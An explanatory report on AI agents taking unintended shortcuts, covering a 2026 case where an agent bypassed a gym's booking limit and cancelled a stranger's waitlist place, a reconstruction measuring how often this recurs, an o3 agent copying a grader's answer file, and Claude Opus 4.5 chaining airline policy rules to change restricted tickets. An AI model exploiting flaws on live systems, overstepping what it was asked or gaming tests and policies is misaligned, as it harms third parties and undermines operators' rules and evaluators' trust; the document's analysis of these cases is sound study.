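# AI agents that use unintended shortcuts in software interfaces: the known cases, their causes and how they are detected

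## How an agent uses an online service, and where the service's rules are enforced

In 2026 an Australian software developer, Andrew Bird, asked an AI agent to book gym classes, and the agent found a way to reserve places outside the gym's normal booking window. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, the agent also removed another member from a waitlist while testing whether it could, then reported that it could not restore that member's place.

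An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software, with little human direction. People give agents chores they would otherwise do on a website, such as booking a class or comparing prices. Sometimes an agent takes an *unintended shortcut*, which is a route to the requested result that the software permits but its owner did not mean to allow. An ordinary programming fault can create such a shortcut. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes the weaknesses in the gym's API as conventional security problems, whether the caller is a person, a script or an agent. How an agent finds such a fault depends on how agents act and where the online service enforces its rules.

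### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, a program that gives the model tools, passes on its actions and returns the results. Bird used a harness called OpenClaw. A tool might run a command, open a web page or send a request over the internet. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, which gives the tool's name and input values in a fixed format. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the harness intercepts this call and handles it.

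OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's own coding agent, puts one cycle at the heart of every agent. The harness sends the user's instruction to the model, together with other text. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. In outline:

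```
text = user's instruction + descriptions of the tools
repeat:
    output = model(text)
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run the tool
        text = text + output + result
    otherwise:
        show output to the user and stop
```

The model can use only what it learned in training and what is in `text`. If a service publishes a rule on a page the agent never opens, and nobody includes it in the instructions, the rule does not affect the agent's next step.

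A refusal is added to the text the model reads, like any other result. After a website returns "not available", the model may apologize to the user, ask a question, or try a different tool call aimed at the same goal. OpenAI describes this retrying as part of the normal cycle, and it is much of what makes agents useful, because a search that fails under one spelling may succeed under another. Agents may also have a long time to keep trying. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests how often agents cheat on tasks, stopped each run after 15 minutes. The OpenClaw harness has a default limit of 48 hours for each attempt by a model, according to its documentation, *Agent loop*.

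The OpenClaw harness checks that the values in a tool call match the format the tool expects, and whoever runs the agent can add a plug-in that blocks chosen calls. Neither check covers a gym's booking rules unless someone adds them. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age (*AI agent hacks gym to book workout*) that the same thing could happen with any harness.

### Clicking through the page or calling the API

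When a person presses a button to book a class online, code in the web page sends a request to the *server*, the company's computer that holds the records. The set of requests that the server accepts from other programs is its *API*, or application programming interface. Only some companies publish an API for outside programmers, but Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026) point out in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* that every modern website has an internal one, because its own pages need it to work. Outsiders can call this internal API even though the owner never intended them to.

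Finding these internal requests takes no special access. Unbrowse, a tool built by Tham and colleagues, opens a site in a browser without a visible window and records the traffic between page and server. It discards advertising, analytics and images, and keeps exchanges that look like API calls, such as those in which the page submits data or the server replies in a structured format. It then works out each request's address, the values it takes, the shape of the reply and the kind of login required. An agent with a browser and a command line can do the same without Unbrowse, and Tham and colleagues treat this as routine work that agents repeat across sites.

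The main attraction of calling an API directly is speed. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated online shops and gave agents the same 91 tasks through different interfaces. Agents that used the web pages took an average of 291 seconds and about 241,000 tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for text). Agents that called the shops' APIs took 62 seconds and about 140,000 tokens. Even a simple search on a web page requires an agent to open the site, find the form, fill it in, submit it and read the results, whereas an API needs one request. Tham and colleagues measured a similar gap on 94 live sites, with 950 milliseconds for direct calls and 3,404 for browser automation. Their result is close to a best case, because the tool already knew the right request and the tasks only involved looking things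 up. Tham also works for the company behind the tool.

API calls used to be more accurate as well. On tasks such as filling a cart and checking out, Steiner and colleagues' agents, which used models from 2025, scored 0.92 out of 1 through the API and 0.77 through the page. That advantage has largely disappeared. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model the same operations once as a screen with buttons and once as an API. The two scores were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and the model scored higher with the screen on two. The tasks were navigation and marking objects in images, which are quite different from booking a class, but the paper also cites outside results in which the strongest agents do as well or better through the screen. It adds that efficiency may still differ. So a current agent that goes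 straight to the API probably does so because that route is quick and direct, and seldom because it can't use the page.

The page still has one clear advantage over an API, its wider reach. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off in which an API offers exact operations with exact values, while mouse and keyboard work on old or closed software that has no accessible API. An agent with both kinds of tool can start on the page and switch to the API when the page hinders the task.

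Steiner and colleagues built the APIs in their simulated shops for agents to call. The programmer of a gym's internal API, however, may have assumed that only the company's own page would call it, and may have enforced some of the rules only in that page.

### Page, server and written terms

Suppose a studio lets members book at most seven days ahead. The studio can put this rule in the web page's code, so that the calendar greys out later dates. But that code runs on the visitor's own machine, and a program that sends its request straight to the server never runs it, so the rule applies only to bookings made through the page.

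The studio can instead enforce the rule on the server, which receives every request, whatever its source, and can refuse those that break the rule. Or the studio can state the rule only in its membership terms. Then no software applies it, and it is enforced only if a staff member notices a violation and complains.

When the customers are human, the three arrangements may look much the same to the studio's staff. Few people booking a yoga class inspect network traffic, so a greyed-out date stops nearly everyone, and staff can go years without noticing that a limit enforced only on the page is a fault. Agents remove that protection because they can write a request to the server as easily as they can press a button.

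Agents can also break page-only rules with or without having seen them. One agent opens the calendar, sees that the date is greyed out and works around the block. Another has learned the booking request from earlier traffic and calls the server without loading the calendar, so it never sees the limit it breaks. The studio's records would show the same early booking in both cases. Telling them apart would require the *transcript*, the full record of the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results.

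Moving a rule to the server does not prevent every problem, because a server can apply each written rule correctly and still allow a *policy loophole*, a sequence of permitted steps whose result the rules were meant to prevent. But most of the trouble in the gym case was simpler and involved two checks that are easy to confuse.

*Authentication* establishes who is sending a request, usually by a password or a token that the browser stores after login. *Authorization* establishes whether that person may do a particular thing to a particular record. Palo Alto Networks distinguishes two checks within authorization. A server may check that members can use the cancel function at all, but not that a particular member may cancel a particular booking. An agent working for a legitimate user passes authentication because it acts through the user's own account, so the service must rely on authorization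 to block actions the user isn't allowed to take.

### A booking service with two faults

Take a fictional yoga studio with a website and a server. Its programmer wrote the seven-day limit into the page:

```
PAGE (runs in the member's browser)
when the member picks a class:
    if class.date > today + 7 days:
        grey out the "Book" button
    otherwise:
        on click, send createBooking(class.id) to the server
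```

The server receives `createBooking`. The left column shows what the programmer wrote, and the right column shows what the server needs:

```
SERVER AS BUILT                      SERVER CORRECTED
createBooking(class_id):             createBooking(class_id):
  user = logged_in_user()              user = logged_in_user()
  if no user: refuse                   if no user: refuse
  class = find_class(class_id)         class = find_class(class_id)

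if class.date > today + 7 days:

refuse
  save_booking(user, class)            save_booking(user, class)
  reply "confirmed"                    reply "confirmed"
```

A member, Lena, tells her agent to book her into the class on the 24th, three weeks away. The agent opens the page and finds the button greyed out. The browser tool also returns the page's code, which contains the name `createBooking` and the number of the class. In its next tool call, the agent sends a `createBooking` request for that class directly to the server. As built, the server checks that Lena is logged in, saves the booking and replies "confirmed", as it would for a class tomorrow. The agent reads the reply and tells Lena that she has a place.

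The corrected server takes the date of the class from its own records and `today` from its own clock. If it relied on a date sent with the request, a caller could send a false one, and enforcement of the rule would again depend on the calling program.

The second fault is in cancellation:

```
SERVER AS BUILT                      SERVER CORRECTED
cancelBooking(booking_id):           cancelBooking(booking_id):
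  user = logged_in_user()              user = logged_in_user()
  if no user: refuse                   if no user: refuse
  b = find_booking(booking_id)         b = find_booking(booking_id)

if b.owner is not user: refuse
  delete b                             delete b
  reply "cancelled"                    reply "cancelled"
```

Both versions check who the user is, but only the corrected one also checks that the booking belongs to that user. A real studio would add an exception for its staff. The page hides the fault because it shows Lena a cancel button only next to her own bookings. Through the API, the uncorrected version lets her delete another member's booking with her own login and that booking's number.

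OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, calls this flaw *Broken Object Level Authorization*, where an "object" is a single record such as a booking. It ranks first in OWASP's 2023 list of API security risks. According to OWASP's entry for the flaw, *API1:2023 Broken Object Level Authorization*, it arises because servers usually do not keep full track of what each visitor is doing and decide which record to open from the identifier sent with the request. The entry rates the flaw as widespread and easy to exploit, and notes that the server's reply is usually enough to show whether an attempt worked. An agent in a loop uses results like this reply to choose its next step.

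Replacing consecutive booking numbers with long random codes makes identifiers harder to guess, but the OWASP entry counts random codes among the identifiers that an attacker can swap. If the studio's page fetches the code of every waitlist entry to display the list, the agent has all the codes. The OWASP entry recommends an authorization check in every endpoint (an address in the API that accepts requests) that receives an identifier and acts on the corresponding record.

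Checking permission on every endpoint is difficult. The reference page *BEE-2008 OWASP API Security Top 10* attributes missed checks to what it calls authorization fatigue, the mental load of writing correct checks across dozens or hundreds of endpoints. A programmer can build the login once and reuse it everywhere, but ownership rules differ from one kind of record to the next, and one forgotten line can leave an endpoint open even if the others are secure. The gym's software seems to have had this problem. According to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*, it checked permission when someone made a reservation or joined a waitlist, but not when someone cancelled. The problem isn't limited to APIs or to careless small firms. Auth0's *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk* notes that broken access control, the wider category of such faults, ranked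 first in OWASP's general list for web software in both 2021 and 2025.

The studio's seven-day fault is a business rule missing from the server, not a case of Broken Object Level Authorization. Lena's early booking doesn't touch anyone else's record, so an ownership check would allow it. An audit limited to missing ownership checks would not find the fault.

### Specification gaming, reward hacking and what falls outside

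Researchers had names for related behaviour well before agents began using online services. *Specification gaming* means meeting the literal statement of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming aimed at the score or test used to train or judge a model.

Thaman gives an example of reward hacking in which an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model had to search a large log file for entries that matched certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. The agent instead listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the grading program used, and copied them out in two calls. It got full marks for correctness, and a separate monitor recorded the cheating. Lena's agent also looked around, found something that nobody had meant it to use, and saved itself work. But no one was scoring Lena's agent, which was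 carrying out a request and broke a studio's rule.

Whether the early booking counts as specification gaming depends on whose purpose matters. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible for cyber security, discussed the gym case in August 2026. ASD (2026) defines specification gaming as finding shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention. By that definition, Lena's early booking is a doubtful case. She got the class she wanted, and the booking conflicted only with the intention of the studio, which presumably set the limit to share out popular classes fairly. The definition would fit much better if her agent cancelled a stranger's place to move her up a waitlist, because few people who ask for a better place in a queue intend for someone else to be removed from it. The term "unintended shortcut" covers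 both cases because it depends on what the service's owner intended.

The term excludes agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions. Willison (2026) reports a challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed an OpenClaw agent to try to make it reveal secrets. None of the 6,000 attempts worked. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, as Bird's did, and its instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. Such resistance protects the agent's user, but not outsiders affected by what the user asks the agent to do.

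A case where the user asks for a break-in is also different. Bird, in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, relays reports that people without expertise asked Mythos, a later Anthropic model, to find flaws that would let them run code on other people's computers, and had working exploits by the next morning. Bird asked his own agent whether it could move him up the waitlist. That is closer to asking for a break-in than a plain booking request is, but he named only the result he wanted, not a method.

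Plain mistakes are not shortcuts either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that timing, window layout and temporary notifications can all change what a click does. If the studio's timetable refreshes just as Lena's agent clicks on Thursday's class, she may end up with a place on Friday, even though the agent used the route that the studio intended.

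## The gym booking case and its reconstruction

ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, published the story of Bird's agent on 10 August 2026, and technology outlets repeated it within days. Nearly everything written since relies on ABC's article or on a blog post Bird wrote some months earlier. In both accounts, the agent set out to book a class and found faults in the gym's software, but the accounts differ on what it did with them.

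### What Bird asked for and what the agent did

According to ABC's account, parts of which the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI Genie in the Wild*, the gym's morning classes filled up fast, and Bird, who found booking them a chore, asked his agent to get him into one. Minutes later, the agent reported a way to book him into classes several weeks ahead, far beyond the gym's limit, though he had not asked for a way around it.

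Bird then asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the waitlist for a class later that week, where he was fourth. The agent replied that the API did not check authorization when someone cancelled another person's reservation. It said it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", the cancellation had gone through, and Bird was now third. The agent also apologized, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quoted its "sorry about that" in the headline.

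Bird was alarmed and asked the agent to reverse the cancellation. The agent answered that it could not add the person back, and Information Age reports that the agent explained why by going through a number of API calls and their authorization rules. The gym software probably checked permissions unevenly, so Bird's login was enough to remove a stranger but not to put them back.

Bird later had the agent email the software provider. According to Bird's own post, the email explained the vulnerability, suggested fixes, and compared the faulty *mutations* (operations that change data in the gym's GraphQL API) with the ones that enforced authorization correctly. Bird added that he had to tell the agent to write the email, so the responsible disclosure was his idea.

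In all, Bird asked for a place in a class, a better waitlist position if possible, a report to the provider and to have the cancellation undone. He did not ask the agent to look for faults, test one on a live system or cancel anyone's place.

The waitlist question is the hard one to classify. A commenter on Schneier's blog wondered why Bird was alarmed, given that he had asked to be moved up. The objection has some merit, because moving from fourth to first in a queue requires three other people to fall behind or drop out. But the person at the front of this queue lost their place entirely rather than just being overtaken. Bird had also asked *whether* the move was possible. The agent could have told him that the cancel function might lack a check and asked whether he wanted to go further. Security testers normally try such a flaw using two accounts of their own, so that a successful test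 harms nobody.

The agent called the cancellation a test, but in the same message it reported Bird's new position as progress. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), states as fact that the agent cancelled the reservation to move its owner up. That may be right, but the agent's message fits either purpose, and only a transcript with the model's reasoning could help to decide between them.

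### Two accounts by the same witness

Bird's post appeared on the website of Affinda, an Australian technology company where he is head of AI. He wrote it in the week that Anthropic announced Mythos, around April 2026, and used the gym story to introduce an argument about that model. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April, but the post gives no date for it. The retellings closest to ABC's article call the user only Andrew, while Men's Fitness and other outlets identify him as Bird.

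| Detail | Bird's post | ABC's account, as others retell it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude; accounts differ on whether the version was given |
| Harness | Not named ("a bot") | OpenClaw |
| Early booking | The agent could book months outside the window | The agent found a way to book weeks or months ahead |
| Bird's question about the waitlist | Absent | He asked to move from fourth to the top |
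| Other members' places | The agent could cancel them | The agent cancelled the first person's place |
| Attempt to undo | Absent | The agent could not restore the place |
| Email to the provider | The agent drafted it on Bird's instruction | The agent wrote and sent it |

The most serious part of the story, the agent's removal of a real person from a waitlist, appears only in ABC's account. Bird's post said that the agent *could* cancel other members' reservations and bump them off the waitlist. The post also omits Bird's question about the waitlist, which makes the agent look more spontaneous than it does in ABC's version. Bird wrote that the model had wandered into the vulnerability by accident. That description fits the early bookings in ABC's account, but there the agent reported the cancellation flaw only after Bird had asked for something that the gym's booking page would not give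 him.

Whether the agent made any early bookings is also unclear. Bird's post and the ABC passage that Schneier reproduced describe only the discovery of the flaw. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent used the flaw to book Bird into classes, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the agent told him it had done so. The accounts also differ on how far ahead the flaw allowed bookings. A commenter on Schneier's blog quoted one sentence from the coverage with "months" and another with "weeks". The difference matters little, since either would be far outside the limit. Whether the agent used the flaw matters more, because an early booking takes a place that another member might have had.

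Even the usual description of the agent may combine the two accounts. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the exact model hadn't been specified, but Willison (2026), who quoted the agent's message on the day ABC published, attributed it to OpenClaw running Opus 4.6. The version number could have come from Bird's post.

### Reasons for doubt

Some commentators who read the post thought a language model had drafted it, and one reported that Pangram, a program for detecting machine-written text, had also flagged it. This is weak evidence about what happened at the gym, because people use language models to write up real events, and the head of AI at a software company is likely to do so. But Bird may not have chosen the post's exact words himself, which weakens any argument that depends on them, including the contrast between "could cancel" and "cancelled".

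Bird's job is a better reason to doubt his account. Affinda sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age quotes the author of the most upvoted comment in a Reddit thread, who took Bird's claims "with a huge grain of salt" for that reason. The post does suit such a company, since Bird argued in it that the real contest in business software is over agents that act on a user's own computer, and that their risks are worth accepting. But he left out the part that later made headlines around the world, which would be odd if he had invented the story to attract customers.

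Bird has also stopped talking about the case. The post is no longer on Affinda's site, though an archived copy survives, and he has not explained why. When the BBC asked for an interview, he said he was unavailable. Someone who had made the story up might go quiet once reporters began to call, but so might someone who had publicly admitted that his software cancelled a stranger's booking, or whose employer disliked the attention. His silence is therefore poor evidence for any of these explanations.

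Other sceptics found the story technically implausible. One commenter on Schneier's blog reasoned that the gym must have exposed its whole waitlist to the internet and let the agent pose as anyone. The agent did need some way to identify the first person's reservation, but it didn't need to pose as anyone else. A server that doesn't check who owns a reservation would accept the cancellation from Bird's own login, and this fault is common.

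Bird's two accounts, published months apart, agree on a detail that an invented story could easily have got wrong, which counts in his favour. In the post, the agent compared mutations that lacked proper authorization with others that had it. In the August account, the agent could remove a person but could not put them back. A server with that mix of checked and unchecked functions would produce this result, though the post never mentions the failed reversal. The agreement is weaker evidence because both accounts come from Bird, who knows how such software works.

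The number of outlets that carried the story doesn't strengthen the evidence. The AI Incident Database bases its entry on two reports, Bird's post and ABC's article, and qualifies it with "reportedly". The OECD's monitor labels its description as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. Information Age shows messages, credited to ABC News, in which Bird and the agent discuss the technical side of the hack, so ABC evidently obtained some of their exchange. Messages can show what an agent reported, but an agent can be wrong about what it has done. The software provider's log of the cancellation would be much stronger evidence, but neither Bird's post nor Information Age names the provider.

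The episode probably happened roughly as ABC reported it. Both accounts support the existence of the two faults, but the evidence for the cancellation and the failed reversal is what Bird told and showed one news organisation, so any conclusion that depends on them is uncertain too.

### Aikido's ten conversations

On 25 August the security company Aikido published a reconstruction that tested whether an agent like Bird's would behave as he had described. According to TechRepublic, Aikido's researchers built a synthetic gym booking app with the two faults described in press reports: a one-week booking limit enforced only on the page, and a `cancelReservation` function that did not check who owned the reservation. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness (version 2026.4.1, from April 2026). The researchers held ten conversations with it, totaling 1,130 messages and tool calls.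 They never explicitly instructed the model to exploit a vulnerability.

The agent got around the booking limit in nine of the ten conversations, and in five of them it did so after the user's first message. In two conversations it cancelled another user's reservation.

The *exploit rate*, the share of runs in which an agent takes an unintended shortcut that is available to it, was therefore 90% for the booking limit and 20% for the cancellation. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of either. The textbook margin of error works badly on so small a sample, and for nine out of ten it would give a range of 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values by pulling the estimate towards the middle before it adds the margin. For an observed share *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

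```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, the centre is 0.789 and the half-width 0.193, so the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| What the agent did | Runs out of 10 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Got around the booking limit | 9 | 60–98% |
| Did so after the user's first message | 5 | 24–76% |
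| Cancelled another user's reservation | 2 | 6–51% |

So the true rate of cancellation in Aikido's set-up could be anywhere from about one in seventeen to about one in two. The rate for the booking limit is almost certainly above one half. The intervals for the two shortcuts don't overlap, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The agent may have cancelled reservations less often than it bypassed the booking limit because cancelling would hurt another person, but it may also have had fewer occasions to do so. An agent asked to book a class far in advance runs into the booking limit at once, but it has little reason to cancel someone's reservation until the user wants a full class or a better place in a queue. TechRepublic doesn't report in how many conversations the user raised the waitlist. If it was only five, the agent cancelled a reservation in two of the five.

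The intervals reflect only random variation across ten runs of this one set-up. They do not cover differences between this app and other apps, between this build of OpenClaw and later ones, or between Opus 4.6 and the models that have since replaced it. The result may also depend a good deal on whether the model reasons before it acts. Aikido ran the model without thinking tokens, the text in which it does this reasoning. Aikido's researchers expected that more reasoning would produce more refusals, but they did not measure the effect. Bird never mentioned whether his own agent used thinking, so the reconstruction may differ from the original on this setting.

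Aikido is also a security company, and alarming results about insecure software are good for its business. The same kind of interest made people distrust Bird. Unlike Bird, Aikido named its model and harness version, and others can build a similar app and repeat the count.

### How the reconstruction bears on Bird's story

Aikido's researchers put both faults into the app they tested, following published descriptions of Bird's story, so they would have got the same results even if he had invented it. The test therefore cannot show that the gym's software had those faults or that anyone lost a place on a waitlist.

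The reconstruction does answer people who doubted that an agent would act this way unprompted. The first half of Bird's story, in which the agent finds a way past the booking limit minutes after an ordinary request, is close to normal behaviour for this model and harness. The cancellation was less common in the test, but that is little evidence against Bird's account, because the cases that reach the news tend to be unusual. Even a rate well below 20% would produce some such cases if enough people gave agents similar errands.

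Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". Aikido's results for cancelling a stranger's reservation are consistent with that, since the agent refrained in eight of ten conversations, but its results for the booking limit are not. However, Opus 4.6 was more than six months old by then, and Aikido did not test the newer models that Steinberger seems to have meant.

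ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) is a machine-written summary of a report in The Hacker News. According to the summary, the agent in one of the two cancellation runs wrote that it regretted the cancellation and recognised an ethical breach. If this is accurate, the model could describe the cancellation as wrong and still carried it out. Bird's agent had also produced an apology, and in both cases the other user had already lost the reservation.

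### Misalignment, excessive helpfulness or a security bug

ASD published a statement on the incident the day after ABC's article and took its facts from that article. ASD classed the event under goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, two risks it had already described in its guidance on AI agents, and named specification gaming as the kind of behaviour involved. It described the removal as achieving Bird's task in an unintended way that he "didn't explicitly approve", which leaves open whether he objected to the removal or welcomed it.

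ASD also listed conditions that make such actions more likely: over-optimisation, ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries, and an agent's ability to exploit security weaknesses. The last three are clear in ABC's account. Bird's question could be read as an instruction, the server failed to enforce the gym's rules, and the agent was able to exploit that failure. Over-optimisation is harder to judge, because the agent stopped after one cancellation and reported it, even though Bird had asked about the top of the list and was still third. ASD's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks might not have helped him, because booking a gym class seems low-risk.

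Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, went further than ASD and told Information Age that the case was a "textbook alignment failure". In her summary, Bird asked for a booking, and the agent took the goal literally, exploited a flaw and then escalated to removing another user. Her summary omits the question that came between the booking and the removal. The agent still went beyond what Bird had asked, but it did not escalate on its own from booking a class to removing another user.

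Bird described the same agent as helpful and not malicious, and wrote that the generous permissions which made it useful had also given it "room to overachieve". Anthropic, the model's developer, counts some kinds of excessive helpfulness as misalignment. Its system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests, lists overly agentic behaviour when operating a computer among the model's misaligned behaviours. This means taking risky actions without first asking permission, which describes the cancellation well. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, so it had documented the tendency before Bird's case became public. Much of the disagreement between Bird and Shafiabady is therefore about what "misaligned" means. Nothing in the case suggests that the agent had hostile aims, but it can still be called misaligned if the word also covers an agent that is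 so eager to help that it acts against what the user or other people would accept.

The remaining view is that this was a security bug and the AI is a distraction. Some commentators joked that an agent can't hack security that isn't there. Shafiabady partly agreed, saying that the real risk was fragile infrastructure and that AI had only found the flaw faster than a person would. Schneier similarly concluded that agents will find and exploit any vulnerability and that defences must improve quickly.

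A correct ownership check would have stopped the cancellation, but the bug explains only why the action was possible. In Aikido's app, the cancellation fault was present in all ten conversations, and the agent used it in two. The difference came from something else, whether the user's wording, the earlier steps in the conversation or chance variation in the model's output. The bug comes closer to fully explaining why the agent bypassed the booking limit, since it used that fault nine times out of ten, though most human members would still have stopped at the greyed-out date.

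Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio spread the responsibility more widely in comments to Information Age. He called Bird's goal the trigger, the agent's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorization the vulnerability, and argued that there should have been safeguards against each. His account fits the evidence better than any single label, and it recognizes the user's part in what happened. The OECD's entry does too, describing the AI system as both "used and misused". "Misused" seems harsh for a man who asked a question and tried to reverse the result, but he had asked an agent with access to a live booking system for a way past three other people, just after it told him it could get around the gym's rules.

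## Permitted steps with a forbidden result: the simulated airline

The gym's software let Bird's agent do things that the gym's rules did not allow. An agent can also follow the wording of all its rules and still defeat the purpose of one. The best-documented example comes from a simulated airline, where Claude Opus 4.5 changed flights for passengers whose tickets did not permit changes.

### How the airline test works

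Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, made the simulated airline as part of τ-bench, a test for such agents. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent plays an airline employee with a written policy and 13 tools, six of which change the airline's records, for example by booking or cancelling a flight. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The second version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), kept the airline and added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools.

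When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the one the answer key would produce. The agent passes only if the two are identical and it has told the customer everything the task requires. This makes grading fast and objective, but it works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran draft tasks with an agent based on gpt-4-turbo and rewrote the customer's instructions until they saw no ambiguity. That model passed only about a third of the airline tasks, so its runs were unlikely to reveal every route through the policy.

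The tools enforce some of the policy's rules. For instance, the agent gets an error if it tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as baggage allowances, exist only in the written policy, and the agent has to apply them itself.

Under one rule, passengers with basic economy tickets, the cheapest and most restricted kind, cannot change their flights. In several tasks, a customer asks for such a change, and the correct response in the answer key is to refuse.

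### Upgrade, change, downgrade

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes conversations in which the model looked for a way around this rule instead of refusing outright. It found one in another part of the policy, which states that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". Suppose a passenger wants to move from a Monday flight to a Wednesday one. The diagram shows the cabin and flight after each step, with the rule that applies:

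```
(basic economy, Monday)
|
|-- change flight: REFUSED
|   basic economy bookings cannot change flights
|
|-- 1. upgrade cabin: ALLOWED
|   any booking can change cabin if the flights stay the same
v
(economy, Monday)
|
|-- 2. change flight: ALLOWED
|   bookings outside basic economy can change flights
v
(economy, Wednesday)
|
|-- 3. downgrade cabin (optional): ALLOWED
|   same rule as step 1
v
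(basic economy, Wednesday)
```

Each rule depends only on the current booking and the next action, not on the ticket the passenger originally bought. At step 2 the booking is in economy, so the ban on changing basic economy flights no longer applies. After step 3 the passenger holds a basic economy ticket for Wednesday, a change the airline would have refused to make in one step.

The model's second route was to cancel the reservation and book a new one for the desired date, which it reasoned was not a "modification". Whether that counts as a loophole depends on when the passenger bought the ticket. The policy lets basic economy passengers cancel within 24 hours of booking, and in the example conversation Yao and colleagues use to introduce the benchmark, the agent refuses a change and then correctly offers to cancel and rebook. Anthropic doesn't say how old the tickets were in the conversations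 it describes.

In one conversation, the customer needed to travel at a different time after a death in the family, and the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that empathy appeared to drive the behaviour. The quotation fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it. A better test would have been a comparison with customers who wanted the same change for trivial reasons, but the card doesn't report one.

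Nor does the card give an exploit rate. It states only that the behaviour arose without explicit instruction and persisted across several versions of the model saved during training. It lists the downgrade as an optional last step, without a count of how often the model took it. The nearest thing to a measurement is a comparison of scores on the original airline test and on a version that Anthropic corrected:

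| Model | Original | Corrected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Opus 4.5's gain can't be used to work out how often it used loopholes, because Anthropic's corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and their grading. Opus 4.5 gained the most, as one would expect if it had lost points for using loopholes, but the older Opus 4.1 gained nearly as much.

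The benchmark is well suited to producing one, because Yao and colleagues designed it for repeated runs of the same task. They proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose an agent refuses a flight change in four of five runs and uses the loophole in the fifth. Its average score is 80%, but pass^2 is 6/10, because only six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two refusals. In each of the other four pairs, one customer gets the new flight and another with the same request does not, which an airline might mind more than the loophole.

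### Good service or a loophole

*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, describes the upgrade route as an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution that failed only because the benchmark had not anticipated it. The model's system card instead describes it as a loophole that led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The announcement was meant to sell the model, and it presents the version that is easiest to defend. It omits the downgrade and the cancel-and-rebook route, though it acknowledges that clever paths around constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

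The policy can be read in two ways. "Can change cabin without changing the flights" may simply mean that a passenger can upgrade and keep the same flights, in which case a later flight change is a separate request under the economy rules. It may also mean that a basic economy passenger can upgrade *only if* the flights stay the same, in which case the agent broke that condition by changing the flights one step later. The model took the first reading. It also wrote that the customer "wants to change the flights, not just the cabin", so it had identified his request as one the cabin rule was not meant for.

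In the upgrade route the passenger pays the difference between the two fares, and the model's reasoning mentioned the extra cost. The airline receives that money but gives up the restriction on changes that came with the cheaper fare. It may still lose money, since a passenger who could not change the ticket might have bought a new one. No other passenger loses a seat, whereas Bird's agent, by his account, took a stranger's place on a waitlist. If the airline refunds the fare difference after the downgrade, it has let the passenger change flights for free.

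At least one real airline has sold the upgrade route. The Points Guy, a travel site, reported that United Airlines had begun to offer a "Switch to Economy" upgrade, which let passengers with basic economy tickets change their flights. On one flight from Fort Lauderdale to Denver, basic economy cost $119, standard economy cost $159 and the upgrade cost $45, five dollars more than the difference. *How to Add United Economy Benefits to a Basic Economy Ticket*, a more recent guide by Luthi and Harrington, describes the same option. The upgrade fee is non-refundable, so a passenger could not recover it by downgrading afterwards. United thus permits the first two steps of the model's route, the upgrade and the flight change, but has removed the financial reason for the third.

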